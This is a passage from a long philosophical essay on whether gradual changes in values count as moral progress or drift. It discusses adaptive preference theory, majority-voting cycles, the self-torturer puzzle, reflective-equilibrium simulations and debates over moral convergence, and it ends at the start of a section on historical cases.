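The number goes up when he moves, because he prefers the new basket, and it rises or stays the same when he gets used to that basket. He therefore can't come back to x₀ and get used to it again, because that would return the number to its first value. The longer proof reaches the same conclusion without comparing how well off someone is under different tastes, a comparison many economists would not accept.

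I don't expect the theorem to apply to moral outlooks as it stands, but anyone writing a moral version would at least know what to look for.

Non-satiation has no obvious moral counterpart, since an outlook with more of both mercy and severity is not clearly better by anyone's standards. Continuity is also doubtful, because some moral changes, such as granting a group legal personhood, do not come in small amounts. The three-city example needs neither condition, so it applies to moral outlooks more readily than the theorem that rules it out.

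### A fixed ranking behind the changing tastes

Theorem 2 is a converse. Von Weizsäcker assumes continuity, non-satiation, the absence of circles, and that what a person ends up buying on a constant budget at constant prices does not depend on his initial tastes. These assumptions imply that preferences are adaptive and that there is a fixed function V on baskets such that an improvement sequence leads from x to y exactly when V(y) is greater than V(x). The person's tastes keep changing, but his long-run purchases look like those of someone with the fixed tastes V.

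A later article, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014), combines the two theorems into the claim that improvement sequences never circle if and only if preferences are adaptive. Given the three cities example, this can hold only with the further conditions in place. The latest statement of the theory is the open-access book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), which keeps both theorems and calls the third condition "single crossing". The book also treats the way people imitate one another as a case of adaptive preferences, which brings the theory closer to moral change, since people rarely go through moral change alone.

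The 2013 paper has an example with two goods. Let them be hours of concerts and hours of football that someone attends in a year. Write z for the ratio of concert hours to football hours he chooses, p for the price of concerts relative to football, and w for an average of his past ratios in which recent ones count more. Then

z = b · w^μ · p^(−1/γ).

Here b is a constant, γ (greater than 1) measures how reluctant he is to replace one good with the other, and μ (at least 0 but less than 1) measures how strongly habit affects his tastes. If μ is 0, his tastes are fixed. If prices stay constant, his habits eventually catch up with his choices, so w equals z, and solving the equation gives his long-run ratio:

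z = b^(1/(1−μ)) · p^(−1/(γ(1−μ))).

Von Weizsäcker considers γ = 2 and μ = ½. If b = 1, a person facing equal prices spends equal time on both. If the price of concerts falls to a quarter, he immediately doubles the ratio to 2. If he then gets used to each new ratio before choosing again, the ratio rises to about 2.8, then 3.4, then 3.7, and gets ever closer to 4. Of the two doublings from 1 to 4, one comes from the lower price and the other from the change in his tastes.

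### How far improvements can lead

For these values of γ, μ and b, V ranks baskets by the product of the two quantities. There is also a simple test for a single step. Someone used to x₁ hours of concerts and x₂ of football prefers y₁ and y₂ whenever x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ is less than 2. (The paper drops an exponent in deriving its demand formula, and this test restores it.)

A person used to 40 hours each of concerts and football would refuse to switch to 200 hours of concerts and 10 of football, because 40/200 + 40/10 is 4.2, which is too high. But he can get there in twelve steps that he would accept, each of which raises his concert hours by about 14 per cent and cuts his football hours by about 11 per cent. The first step takes him to roughly 45.7 and 35.6 hours, which narrowly passes the test, and the others pass by the same margin. Once there, he would refuse to go back to 40 hours of each.

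He might not stay a music lover either. Two hundred smaller steps of the same kind would take him from 200 hours of concerts and 10 of football to 10 of concerts and 210 of football, and again he would approve of every step. The product of his hours has risen from 1,600 to 2,000 to 2,100, so he has not gone in a circle and never will. But at the start he would have rejected both the life devoted to concerts and the later one devoted to football.

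Adaptive preferences therefore protect much less against drift than against circling. If the steps are small enough, what someone wants can change greatly while V rises by an arbitrarily small amount.

These results also make later approval weak evidence that a sequence of changes was wise. If no improvement sequence can circle, then nobody at the end of one prefers its beginning, because going back would then be an improvement and would complete a circle. We can know this without knowing where the sequence leads. We cannot judge whether the concert lover's twelve steps were wise from his satisfaction with them, since he would have been just as satisfied after another twelve that led to football. Regret is more informative, and the definition of adaptive preferences explains why. If someone accustomed to y would rather have x, then someone accustomed to x would rather keep it, so neither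 favours y even though one of them is accustomed to it.

Von Weizsäcker has more confidence in later approval. He describes "preference entrepreneurs", such as his prime example, Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have voted against. Customers get used to the product, buy it in large quantities and so agree that launching it was a good idea. This is a reasonable defence of a phone, which customers can stop buying, but it would be a poor defence of a moral reform, because later generations would tend to approve of the reform whether or not it was an improvement.

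### Two resting places

Theorem 2 assumes that the long-run result does not depend on a person's initial tastes. Near the end of the paper, von Weizsäcker drops this assumption and says he can still derive a ranking V, at least for two goods. But someone with a given budget may now settle at either of two baskets, A or B, which is a very simple form of path dependence. His initial tastes determine which side of the watershed between A and B he starts on, and therefore which basket he ends at.

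Suppose V ranks B higher. A person at A does not want to move, because every small change he can afford looks worse to him. An improvement sequence leads from A to B, but its early steps cost more than his budget allows. If he knew about it, he could borrow money, follow the sequence to a basket slightly cheaper than B, and repay the debt with the savings. Von Weizsäcker thinks most people would never find out, because they see that small moves don't help, and they don't want to experiment with large ones.

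He suspects whole countries are in this position. The British, the Germans and the Swiss pay for health care quite differently, and each country strongly prefers its own system. He guesses the three systems have different values of V, in which case two of the three countries could improve by changing, though neither is likely to. He offers no measurement of V for health systems, so the example illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it.

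Other people can also exploit path dependence. An advertiser, for example, may profit by pushing a customer's tastes across the watershed, so that he settles at A instead of B. Von Weizsäcker is unconvinced by economists' older claim that persuasive advertising distorts people's true preferences, because he sees no reason why the preferences they had before should be the true ones. He proposes asking whether the advertising keeps people at an inferior resting place that they would otherwise leave, as cigarette advertising may do to smokers who lack the willpower to go through the steps of quitting.

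This is more useful than asking whether a message changed someone's values, since almost any persuasive message does. But applying it to moral persuasion requires a ranking of outlooks that does not depend on who is asking, and nobody has shown that such a ranking exists.

### Is the end of the chain better?

Even where V exists, it only records which baskets people can reach from which others by approved steps. Von Weizsäcker adds an Improvement Axiom to get from this to a claim about what is better. Under the axiom, people who can either keep the same basket forever or follow an improvement sequence from it choose the sequence, provided they expect it won't bring them back to the start. He regards this as a weak assumption, since people generally want improvements even when they know their wants will change.

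The economist Christoph Vanberg (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, disputes this. He accepts that people tend to value what they have chosen before. But he points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference, because it has people compare whole histories, while the rest of the theory has them compare baskets at a given moment. It is also not obvious that they would choose as the axiom says. Someone might gladly agree to a sequence that ends with him enjoying the piano, but tobacco and alcohol also create a taste for themselves, and many people would refuse to start a sequence that they knew would end in addiction.

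Vanberg's other objection starts from a case where a person prefers x to z, but x, y, z is an improvement sequence. Von Weizsäcker is willing to call z better than x in a sense, but the person at x disagrees, so the judgement must be the economist's. If the economist is right, there is a case for skipping y and imposing z, as when a parent forces a child to play the piano. Vanberg thinks this fits badly with von Weizsäcker's commitment to individual freedom. If what matters is that people choose for themselves, nobody needs a single correct ranking, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

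This objection is even more serious for moral change. The concert lover at 40 and 40 who refuses to jump to 200 and 10 could be underestimating how much he would enjoy it. But people who refuse to jump to a distant moral outlook usually think it would be wrong to live by it, and learning that they could be brought to accept it gradually would probably alarm them. Von Weizsäcker could reply that he recommends only the steps, never the jump, but then V adds nothing to the appeal the steps already have.

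### Majority votes that leave everyone worse off

Von Weizsäcker expects majority voting to produce stagnation, because voters with adaptive preferences prefer to keep what they have. By contrast, Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) proves a well-known theorem about voters whose preferences are fixed. When policies differ in two or more respects, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless some policy can survive a vote against every alternative.

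Policies can be plotted on a graph, with one axis for how severely the law punishes offenders and the other for how much the state gives to the poor. Three voters have ideal policies at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5.2), and each prefers policies nearer his ideal. The first policy, (3, 1.73), is almost exactly in the middle of the three ideals. The table shows how far each successive policy is from each voter's ideal.

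| Policy | Voter at (0, 0) | Voter at (6, 0) | Voter at (3, 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.73) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| (3, −1.6) | 3.40 | 3.40 | 6.80 |
| (8.8, 1.8) | 8.98 | 3.33 | 6.72 |
| (−2.8, 8.4) | 8.85 | 12.17 | 6.62 |

The first and second voters approve of the first move, the second and third approve of the next, and the first and third approve of the last, so each move passes two to one. Yet all three voters end up farther from their ideals than they started, and they would vote unanimously to go back, which would complete a circle.

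Whoever draws up the proposals can reflect the current policy across the straight line through two voters' ideal points. Both voters are exactly as far from the mirror image as from the current policy, so they will vote for a point slightly closer to the line than the image. The third voter may lose a great deal, but the other two outvote him. By repeating this with other pairs, the proposer can move the policy as far out as he likes.

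McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that the result holds even when preferences are not measured by distance, provided that each person's preferences are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide in any small region. A majority path then joins almost any two points, and it can end, as in the table, at a point that everybody likes less than some alternative.

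As a model of moral drift, this has the obvious defect that nobody's values change. Different majorities approve different steps, but the voters keep the same ideals throughout and can see at the end that things have gone badly, whereas people at the end of moral drift are content. Someone must also choose the proposals carefully, and voters who foresaw the later votes might reject the first proposal. Nothing like this can happen on a single scale, such as the one from 0 to 100, if everyone prefers positions nearer their own ideal. The middle voter's ideal then beats every other position, so majority votes cannot lead away from it.

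The theorem is still a reason for caution about historical evidence, because a record in which majorities approved every reform might suggest that a society's values moved step by step even if its members kept their values and the coalitions changed. The theorem is also relevant to a person who, like Carlsmith's Bob, decides moral questions by imagining a vote among representatives of several outlooks. If they decide by simple majority on issues with more than one dimension, the order in which questions occur to him could lead him to a position that every representative considers worse than where he began.

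### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar chain of choices by a single person whose tastes do not change. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), a man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small for him to feel. At the start of each week he may try out other settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or advance it by one setting for $10,000, but he can never reverse an advance.

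Every week he has the same good reason to advance, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings far enough apart do feel different, and the highest are so painful that he would give up his whole fortune, up to ten million dollars, to return to 0. He therefore prefers each setting up to 1,000 to the one before it, yet prefers 0 to 1,000.

The self-torturer's offer resembles the one that Alexander's Gandhi gets, but the two men go wrong for different reasons. Each pill makes Gandhi less reluctant to kill, so the standard he judges by changes. The self-torturer hates pain as much at setting 900 as he did at 0, and he would see his mistake even with his original preferences. He goes wrong because his preferences, which stay the same throughout, do not form a single ranking.

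Quinn thought the man should use the trial periods to find a reasonable place to stop, decide on it in advance, and then stick to it. When the man gets there, he will prefer the next setting to the one he is on, as he did every week before. Quinn did not conclude that these preferences must be wrong, but he denied that they give the man sufficient reason to abandon his plan.

A natural objection is that the steps cannot all be harmless. If setting 1,000 is agony and setting 0 is not, perhaps some steps make the man slightly worse off without his noticing, in which case his weekly reasoning contains a false premise. The objection has some force for pain, though it depends on whether there can be differences in pain that nobody feels. It helps little with moral change, because the people taking a step usually notice the difference and like it.

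Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman gave a different reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). They start from the fact that the man wants not only money and comfort at each moment but also a life reasonably free of pain. Living such a life is a vague project, because there is no exact setting at which he fails in it. Many ordinary projects are like this. Someone writing a book can always take another afternoon off without thereby failing to write it, but she will fail if she takes every afternoon off.

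On their view, such a project permits the man to stop at a setting even though the next one, considered by itself, would be better. He must stop at some point before it is too late, but reason does not determine exactly when. If he goes on to 1,000, the whole series of choices is a failure, though no single choice in it has to be. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain why he should stop by appealing to a goal he has all along, whereas Quinn appeals to the man's earlier decision.

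This would be an attractive way to think about moral change. A society might aim to stay faithful to what its founders cared about. It could accept that no single reform betrays them and still refuse some reforms to protect that overall aim.

But the man in Tenenbaum and Raffman's example can count on keeping his goal. At setting 500 he still wants to avoid pain, so he still has his reason to stop. A society halfway through a long moral change may care less about its founders than it used to, and if it has lost the project altogether, it no longer has that reason to stop. The reply works best for people who keep some concern unchanged through many steps.

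### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have often recommended reflective equilibrium as a way to revise moral views while keeping a connection to the original ones, but have mostly described it loosely. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned it into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). The model has a small set of sentences and their negations, and a set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. An imaginary inquirer starts with some commitments (sentences she accepts) and looks for a theory (a set of principles).

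Suppose she thinks it wrong to break a promise to a friend, wrong to break one to a stranger, and right to break one to save a life. The principle "never break a promise" agrees with the first two judgements but conflicts with the third. She can look for a more complicated principle or give up the third judgement.

The model settles such conflicts with a score that combines how well the theory accounts for her commitments, how much it implies with few principles, and how faithful her commitments are to her initial ones. The standard weights are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, respectively. She first picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and alternates until neither changes. If several candidates tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise the computer picks one at random.

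This process cannot go in a circle. Every change raises the same score, and there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theories. The argument resembles von Weizsäcker's short proof, but here the fixed scale is built into the model. The model measures faithfulness against the inquirer's first commitments, so it contains a weak anchored rule. If it measured faithfulness against her latest commitments, the scale would change from round to round and the argument would no longer apply.

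Andreas Freivogel used the model to ask whether people who begin with different views come to agree. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), he reported that the simulated inquirers did not generally reach the same position, but that the process increased agreement between them. Because of the random choices, even a single starting position can lead to more than one endpoint. Freivogel concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one outlook, but not just any outlook.

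This is roughly the limited agreement that Carlsmith hoped for among his idealised selves, though the simulated inquirers have an easier task than people do. They consider the same sentences, accept the same arguments and give the same weights to simplicity and faithfulness, which may explain some of the increase in agreement. People who disagree about morality often also disagree about these things.

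The original model also lets the inquirer consider every possible position before she picks one, so she can move a long way in one round. Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean later compared it with versions in which she considers only positions close to her current one. She can get stuck in those versions, which are more like a society that changes its values in small steps.

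## Whether values the past would reject can still be progress

Schwitzgebel's sceptic points out that anyone who holds the prevailing values will, almost by definition, rate them above earlier ones. If this circularity objection to talk of moral progress is right, people's feeling that values have improved proves nothing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take the objection seriously and remark in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that it is trivial that values have trended toward modern ones.

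Coin tosses can produce the same impression. Suppose a society's values move one point up or down a scale at each step, depending on a toss. After 100 steps, its members measure how far earlier generations' values were from their own. The typical distance is the square root of the number of steps in between, so it is 10 points at 100 steps back, 8 at 64 and 6 at 36. Values seem to have been moving toward the present ones all along, and even to have sped up, since the first 36 steps reduced the distance by 2 points and the last 36 reduced it by 6.

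The objection removes one piece of evidence for progress but provides no evidence against it. It also applies only to prevailing values, and people with unusual values can easily conclude that history has gone against them. The Forethought paper gives the example of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States might now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian may see the smaller actual population as an enormous loss. People who aren't utilitarians can also object to factory farms, which did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year.

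To answer the objection, we need a test that people could apply to a series of changes without first adopting the values those changes led to.

### Progress and the passage of time

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged people to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. His *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* responds to readers who didn't see why they should care what future generations would think of them. They argued that later values would be different for no particular reason, and that it was circular to call the growing acceptance of homosexuality progress.

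He answers that he uses "progress" to mean changes that the reader considers improvements, not just whatever changes happen to come. The reader might consider them improvements because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. He calls himself a "quasi-realist", meaning that he doubts morality is objective but still cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more. Similarly, someone can think taste in art is subjective and still want to improve their own.

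The distinction is sound, and it refutes the idea that future opinions have authority just because they come later. But it leaves readers to decide which changes are progress, and they have only their present values to judge by. Karnofsky more or less accepts this. His only reply to people who see the acceptance of homosexuality as a random change is that the disagreement is deep and his series isn't for them.

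Armstrong defines moral degeneration relative to an observer rather than by a neutral standard. It occurs when other people's values move away from the observer's own. By this definition, he expects some degeneration in the future, and he thinks people in the past would see plenty in the present, for example in how little time we spend with our second cousins. He also expects progress, because many of the clearest improvements consist of treating mistreated people better, and almost anyone who knew the facts would agree that those people benefit.

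One reader found the definition odd because if values only wander, the later ones are different from ours, not worse. Armstrong can reply that by "worse" he only meant "different from ours", but then an observer at the end of the same sequence will correctly call the change progress. His remark about who gains is more promising, since people at the start and end of a sequence can agree on who gained. They may still disagree about whether the gain matters, or whether it matters more than what somebody else lost.

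### Moral truth as the standard

For a moral realist, a change is progress if it brings people closer to the moral truth, whatever people before or after the change think. But nobody living through these changes can directly check whether they meet that standard. Buchanan and Powell point out that a realist could treat today's norms as the fixed measure of progress only by supposing that humans can now discern all the moral facts, which is hard to believe given past moral errors.

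Sauer distinguishes two things people may mean when they say that progress requires moral facts. They may mean that calling a change an improvement makes sense only if there are such facts, or that the facts helped cause the change. If moral truth doesn't influence how a society changes, a society that approaches it does so by luck. A realist who thinks it does have an influence should be able to explain how. Perhaps people who know more and reason better tend to find moral truth, or perhaps it exerts a steady pull, which Schwitzgebel looks for by comparing history with a random walk. People inside a sequence of value changes can look for better information and better reasoning, but anti-realists can do this too, so realism by itself gives us no extra way to tell whether a change is progress.

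### Problems solved and concepts deepened

Philip Kitcher argues that morality can progress without approaching a final goal. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats morality as a kind of social technology. On his account, early humans cared about one another, but not reliably, and their failures led to conflict. They made rules to deal with this problem, and the rules improved as they dealt with it better. This is progress away from a problem, as when engineers make a pump that leaks less without having any idea of a perfect pump. In a passage that Sauer quotes, Kitcher explains that such progress is easier to judge locally, because one can examine how well a society performs a single function, whereas global comparisons involve many functions at once.

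Judging progress by whether a problem has been solved works well when the problem stays the same. If earlier and later generations both want fewer killings, they can count the killings. But a society can also get rid of a problem by ceasing to mind it. Where gentlemen fought duels, an unanswered insult was a serious matter. The end of duelling left insults unanswered, but people no longer thought that honour needed that kind of defence. A duellist could fairly object that his successors had stopped caring about the problem without solving it.

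Kitcher could say that the duellist's problem matters less than the failures of altruism that morality arose to deal with. That gives a fixed point, though people may ask why morality's original function should settle what it is for. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he relies more on complaints from people whom an arrangement hurts. A complaint is justified if everyone affected would uphold it in a well-informed conversation in which they took one another's interests seriously. This test would expose much drift, but not drift that leaves nobody to complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in the Forethought paper that chickens cannot organise or strike, and that people may one day design digital minds that enjoy their servitude.

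Moody-Adams's account suits the duellist better. If progress is a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, one could argue that his successors understood honour better than he did, because they saw that a man shows it by keeping his word rather than by shooting well. The argument starts from something the duellist values, so he might come to accept it. Sauer suspects she is right that progress rarely involves discovering new principles. He adds that a society can become less racist either by changing its norms or by complying better with anti-racist norms it already had. In the second case, the society's values may not have changed, and people at the start who dislike the result are objecting to their own principles being followed.

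It is harder to tell whether people have come to understand a concept better or have replaced it with a new one under the same name. Each of Armstrong's seven selves could claim to understand altruism better than the one before, but the first and the seventh would disagree about what altruism is for.

Moody-Adams also confines judgements of progress to particular practices and periods, but a judgement about a short period may turn out to be wrong when a longer one is considered. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, imagines a world that is rapidly getting very bad, with one slight improvement along the way that was necessary for the rest of the decline. He doubts that we would call the improvement moral progress. If he is right, a change can solve a real problem and still not count as progress because of its later effects, which the people making the change can't yet know.

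### Better conditions for judging

Buchanan and Powell respond to this uncertainty by leaving the standard open to revision. They list kinds of progress, such as better compliance with valid norms and better motives, but allow that any item on the list might be a mistake and that new kinds may appear. Earlier generations were often wrong about morality, and the present one has the same biases. Anti-realists have as much reason as realists to keep the standard open. Someone who thinks the valid norms are those that ideal reasoning would produce should admit that nobody reasons under ideal conditions.

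Buchanan and Powell allow that even the idea of progress may change. Slavery in the United States ended with a civil war in which around 700,000 combatants died, whereas the British Empire, they say, abolished it without bloodshed. If peaceful reform became common enough, people might no longer count a change as progress if it took so many deaths. Buchanan and Powell see this flexibility as a strength. But if a society's idea of progress changes along with its other values, its members will find it harder to notice that it has gone wrong.

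An obvious complaint is that this account is humble but says too little. Measuring progress by closeness to an ideal society would give it more content, but Buchanan and Powell reject that approach, following the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal resembles our own society, we can judge it fairly well, but it probably reflects our own limitations. If it is very different, we can't know whether it would work or suit the people living in it. Buchanan and Powell favor small improvements, while admitting that these may leave the worst injustices untouched. They also want disadvantaged people to have a real hearing and bold experiments in living to continue alongside the small improvements.

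Buchanan and Powell's more useful proposal is that judgements of progress are more reliable when the people making them are well informed, hear from everyone concerned, and guard against predictable biases. Being well informed includes knowing what happens when people follow a norm, how norms have changed before, and what the alternatives are. Great inequality is one source of bias. They retell Tocqueville's story of a French noblewoman before the Revolution. In a letter to her daughter she is a thoughtful, affectionate grandmother until she mentions a local protest against taxes. The authorities had broken its leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she thought this set a fine example.

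We can check most of these conditions without knowing which values they will produce. Meeting them can also settle some disputes by standards the losing side accepts. Where a society keeps women out of higher education, they have little chance to show what they can do, so everyday experience seems to confirm the belief that they are less capable. Once they are admitted and do well, opponents who relied on that belief have evidence against it that they should accept by their own standards.

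But Buchanan and Powell include a degree of equality among the conditions for judging well. They also hold that people can best judge whether human rights are progress where those rights already exist to a sufficient extent. A defender of hierarchy will point out that this test includes the values it is supposed to assess. Buchanan and Powell would answer that inequality matters here because it produces ignorance and weakens sympathy. That factual claim is plausible, but it won't persuade someone who knows the facts and still thinks rank matters.

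### Explaining the earlier view's failures

Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre look for a test that the losing side could accept, and both take it from the history of science. MacIntyre argued in a 1977 essay on "epistemological crises" that Galileo's physics was better than what came before partly because it explained the difficulties its predecessors had run into. Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, applies the same test to ethics. He argues that people can judge whether moving from one moral outlook to another reduces error, even without a neutral standard to measure either against. The later outlook is better if it explains the earlier one's failures in terms that people who hold the earlier one can accept, and the earlier one can't explain the later one's failures in the same way.

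The noblewoman cared about suffering, at least in her own family, and her religion presumably told her that the villagers had souls like hers. Yet she felt nothing when one of them died in agony. She could have recognised this as a failure. Tocqueville thought that extreme inequality of position had made such callousness possible. She could have accepted this explanation without giving up any of her beliefs, since she knew that people feel most for those they live among. She could even have tested it by imagining a cousin on the wheel.

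She might also explain our views by saying that we have grown squeamish because we have forgotten what mobs do, and that a government that won't make examples of people will soon lose control of them. We want peace too, so she is arguing in terms we accept. But if she were right, violence would have risen as punishments became milder. European states stopped breaking people on the wheel, and homicide is now far below its level in her day. More reliable policing and other changes probably account for much of the fall, but order evidently didn't depend on the wheel.

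So the later outlook does better on the question of pity, by standards she shares. She may also have thought that rebels offend against an order established by God and that a terrible punishment repairs that order. Taylor thinks such executions once made sense because people believed in a cosmic order of this kind, and came to seem senseless as the belief faded. To establish that the later outlook is better on this point too, its defenders would have to show her, in her own terms, that the belief was an error. They may not be able to, in which case the test doesn't show which outlook is better.

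MacIntyre sets out stricter conditions in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) for a tradition in crisis. New ideas resolve the crisis only if they solve the problem, explain why the tradition could not solve it before, and preserve some continuity with the tradition's defining beliefs. He doesn't think modern morality does well by this standard. He argues that the tradition of Thomas Aquinas can explain the failures of Enlightenment moral philosophy better than Enlightenment moral philosophy can explain the failures of that tradition, so the test, at least as he applies it, does not automatically favour the later view.

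The test also gives sensible results in some of the imaginary cases. After a hundred pills, Gandhi can't point to anything his earlier self overlooked, because the pills taught him nothing. People who leave the bliss machine convinced that nothing else matters can say the rest of us don't know what we are missing, but that explains our failure to agree only to someone who has already been inside.

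As with approval, however, each set of values in a sequence can pass this test against the one before it while the last fails against the first. Suppose that people who value charity are succeeded by people who value the relief of suffering above everything, and who explain their predecessors' callousness as a failure of charity. A third group then sedates anyone unhappy, with or without consent, and explains that the second group left suffering unrelieved out of squeamishness. Each group explains the previous group's failures in terms that group accepts. But the first group would reject the third group's explanation, because it never thought charity was merely the removal of pain. The final values must therefore also pass the test against the starting values, and after many steps the two may share little common ground for argument.

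### The charge of smugness

Sauer answers the circularity objection by arguing that we also judge the science and technology of the past by present standards, and he asks what other standards we would use. He also denies that choosing the present's moral standards over the past's is arbitrary. It would be arbitrary if a society of chess players woke up as poker players and declared chess inferior. But suppose chess had suited only some of them, the discontented had protested, and the society had introduced poker rules a few at a time. Suppose also that the new game suited more people and the backgammon players next door began to copy it. Sauer thinks this would be learning. He compares it to the way modern biology grew out of a religious outlook that proved unsustainable by that outlook's own standards.

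Much of this would be equally true of drift. The society that moved from 0 to 40 on the scale also changed gradually, from within, and with the approval of its members. The comparison with science helps only if morality has something like a successful prediction, which people can observe even if they dislike the new theory.

The story's better evidence comes from people who don't hold the endpoint's values. The discontented chess players were judging by the standards they had before the change, and the backgammon players by those of another society. Sauer gives a real example of such copying in the medieval law of Magdeburg, which, among other things, stopped holding fathers responsible for murders their sons had committed. Over the following centuries, more than eighty cities adopted the town's charter, laws and institutions. These must have appealed to the cities by their own standards,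 though Magdeburg's prosperity may have attracted them more than its view of guilt. Sauer himself calls the process "deeply path-dependent", because societies never discover many possible moral innovations.

He is impatient with people who ask whether each proposed change is really progress. He says that nobody can know in advance, and that the question wrongly implies a society will be stuck with the result, when it could try out a new norm and extend it if it works. Trying out norms is good advice only if people can still be disappointed by a norm once they are used to it.

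### What an anti-realist can say

An anti-realist can't say that people at the start failed to see a moral fact. If she thinks that "better" only means "preferred by me", she has to say that the endpoint is worse by their standards and better by their descendants', and that no further question remains. This view is consistent, and she can still fight for her own values, but she can't treat their victory as the discovery of a moral fact.

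Most anti-realists want to say more, and they can if they ask why the people at the start reject the endpoint. The duellist may reject it because he hasn't thought about what honour is. If he would accept it once he had, it is progress by his own standards, even though he rejects it now. If the noblewoman would still insist on rank after learning everything relevant, an anti-realist has no grounds for calling its decline progress by her standards, though we are glad of it. The man on the wheel belonged to the same society, and he would probably have welcomed much of what she rejected. People who say that "the past" would reject our values are often describing only the people whose letters survive.

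This answer relies on idealised values, so it doesn't settle the question if the noblewoman's conclusion would depend on what she read first, which Carlsmith suspects can happen.

An anti-realist may also care more about how later people form their values than about what those values are. Many parents want their children to make up their own minds, and know that they may dislike the result. A society with this attitude could accept a future whose values it rejects, provided nobody forced or deceived people along the way. It would have little reason to object to drift, which can happen without either.

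### Would reflection lead people to agree?

If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, an anti-realist would have a standard for moral progress that didn't depend on where anyone started. Whether reflection would produce this agreement is a separate question from whether realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online discussion, describes an anti-realist Kantian and a realist who both expect all human beings to converge. They disagree only about whether what people converge on is the truth.

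MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge. In their Forethought paper, they consider whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it. They set this high bar because a companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

They don't take much comfort from today's agreement. People with very different outlooks all value health and wealth, but those are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences will both want to cure diseases, but with enough technology, the first might aim for an undifferentiated bliss that leaves hardly any preferences to satisfy. Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when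 its president, under pressure from the US government, reported a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles.

Sauer gives much more weight to present agreement, arguing that people across cultures and periods have always shared their most basic values, so there is no convergence for realists to explain. Both views could be right if the shared values mostly concern universal needs, and serious disagreements begin once people have met those needs. Sauer's point would then apply more to the last few centuries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's to a distant and very rich future.

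MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not realism is true. If realism is true, they think the correct ethics would probably strike most people as weird and even alien. People might then learn it and not act on it, or, if moral beliefs always motivate, they might prefer not to learn it. If anti-realism is true, there is little to guide different people to the same moral views. Two utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their intuitions and how far to let reflection take them from their present values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to correct many factual and logical mistakes, but they don't think this would remove differences in starting points and methods.

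The realist half of this argument gives us less reason to treat the past's disapproval as a warning. If the moral truth is very different from what people believe at the start, they will reject real progress about as readily as they reject drift.

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarised the paper for an online forum, where a commenter called OscarD was more hopeful. OscarD suggested that as people become richer, happier and less damaged by childhood abuse, they may have more time and capacity to think about ethics. A minority who actively look for what is good could also gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that thinking about ethics has to compete with other leisure activities, as the very rich demonstrate, and that bad views may spread better than good ones. OscarD thought this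 minority's influence would still help if a view's truth had no effect on how well it spread, and would fail only if true views spread worse.

OscarD also said that two dimensions seemed an arbitrary choice for a model in which each person's view wanders at random from a shared starting point, so that people drift further apart the longer they reflect. Moorhouse agreed, though both thought people would still drift apart with more dimensions.

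More importantly, nothing in the model pulls the wanderers together. Suppose two people start at the same point on a single scale and each takes random steps of one point. The typical gap between them is about 14 points after a hundred steps and 141 after ten thousand. Now suppose that before each step they also move a tenth of the way back toward some common position. The gap then settles at a little over 3 points and stays there. Even a weak pull therefore keeps them close in the long run, but we could not tell from their agreement whether the pull came from truth or mere catchiness.

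MacAskill and Moorhouse's own view also depends on whether something in the world draws very different minds toward the same values. Many people expect that humans would agree with one another after reflection, but that aliens and AI systems would not agree with them. The Forethought paper argues that this is less plausible than either convergence among very different minds or almost no convergence at all, because shared human preferences are too weak to pick out one precise view.

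This pessimism is about reaching almost exact agreement, but ordinary moral progress needs much less. People can agree that nobody should die on the wheel without agreeing on which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put more hope in compromise between groups that never agree. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies. Each group would get most of what it wanted, whether or not its values had improved.

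## Historical cases: usury, slavery and Nazi Germany

Writers on moral change often discuss a few episodes in European history. The Catholic Church gave up its ban on lending at interest, Britain turned against slavery, and many Germans got used to persecution under the Nazis. For each episode, it helps to ask what people believed at the start, who approved of each step and why, and what people at the start would have thought of the outcome.

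### Lending at interest

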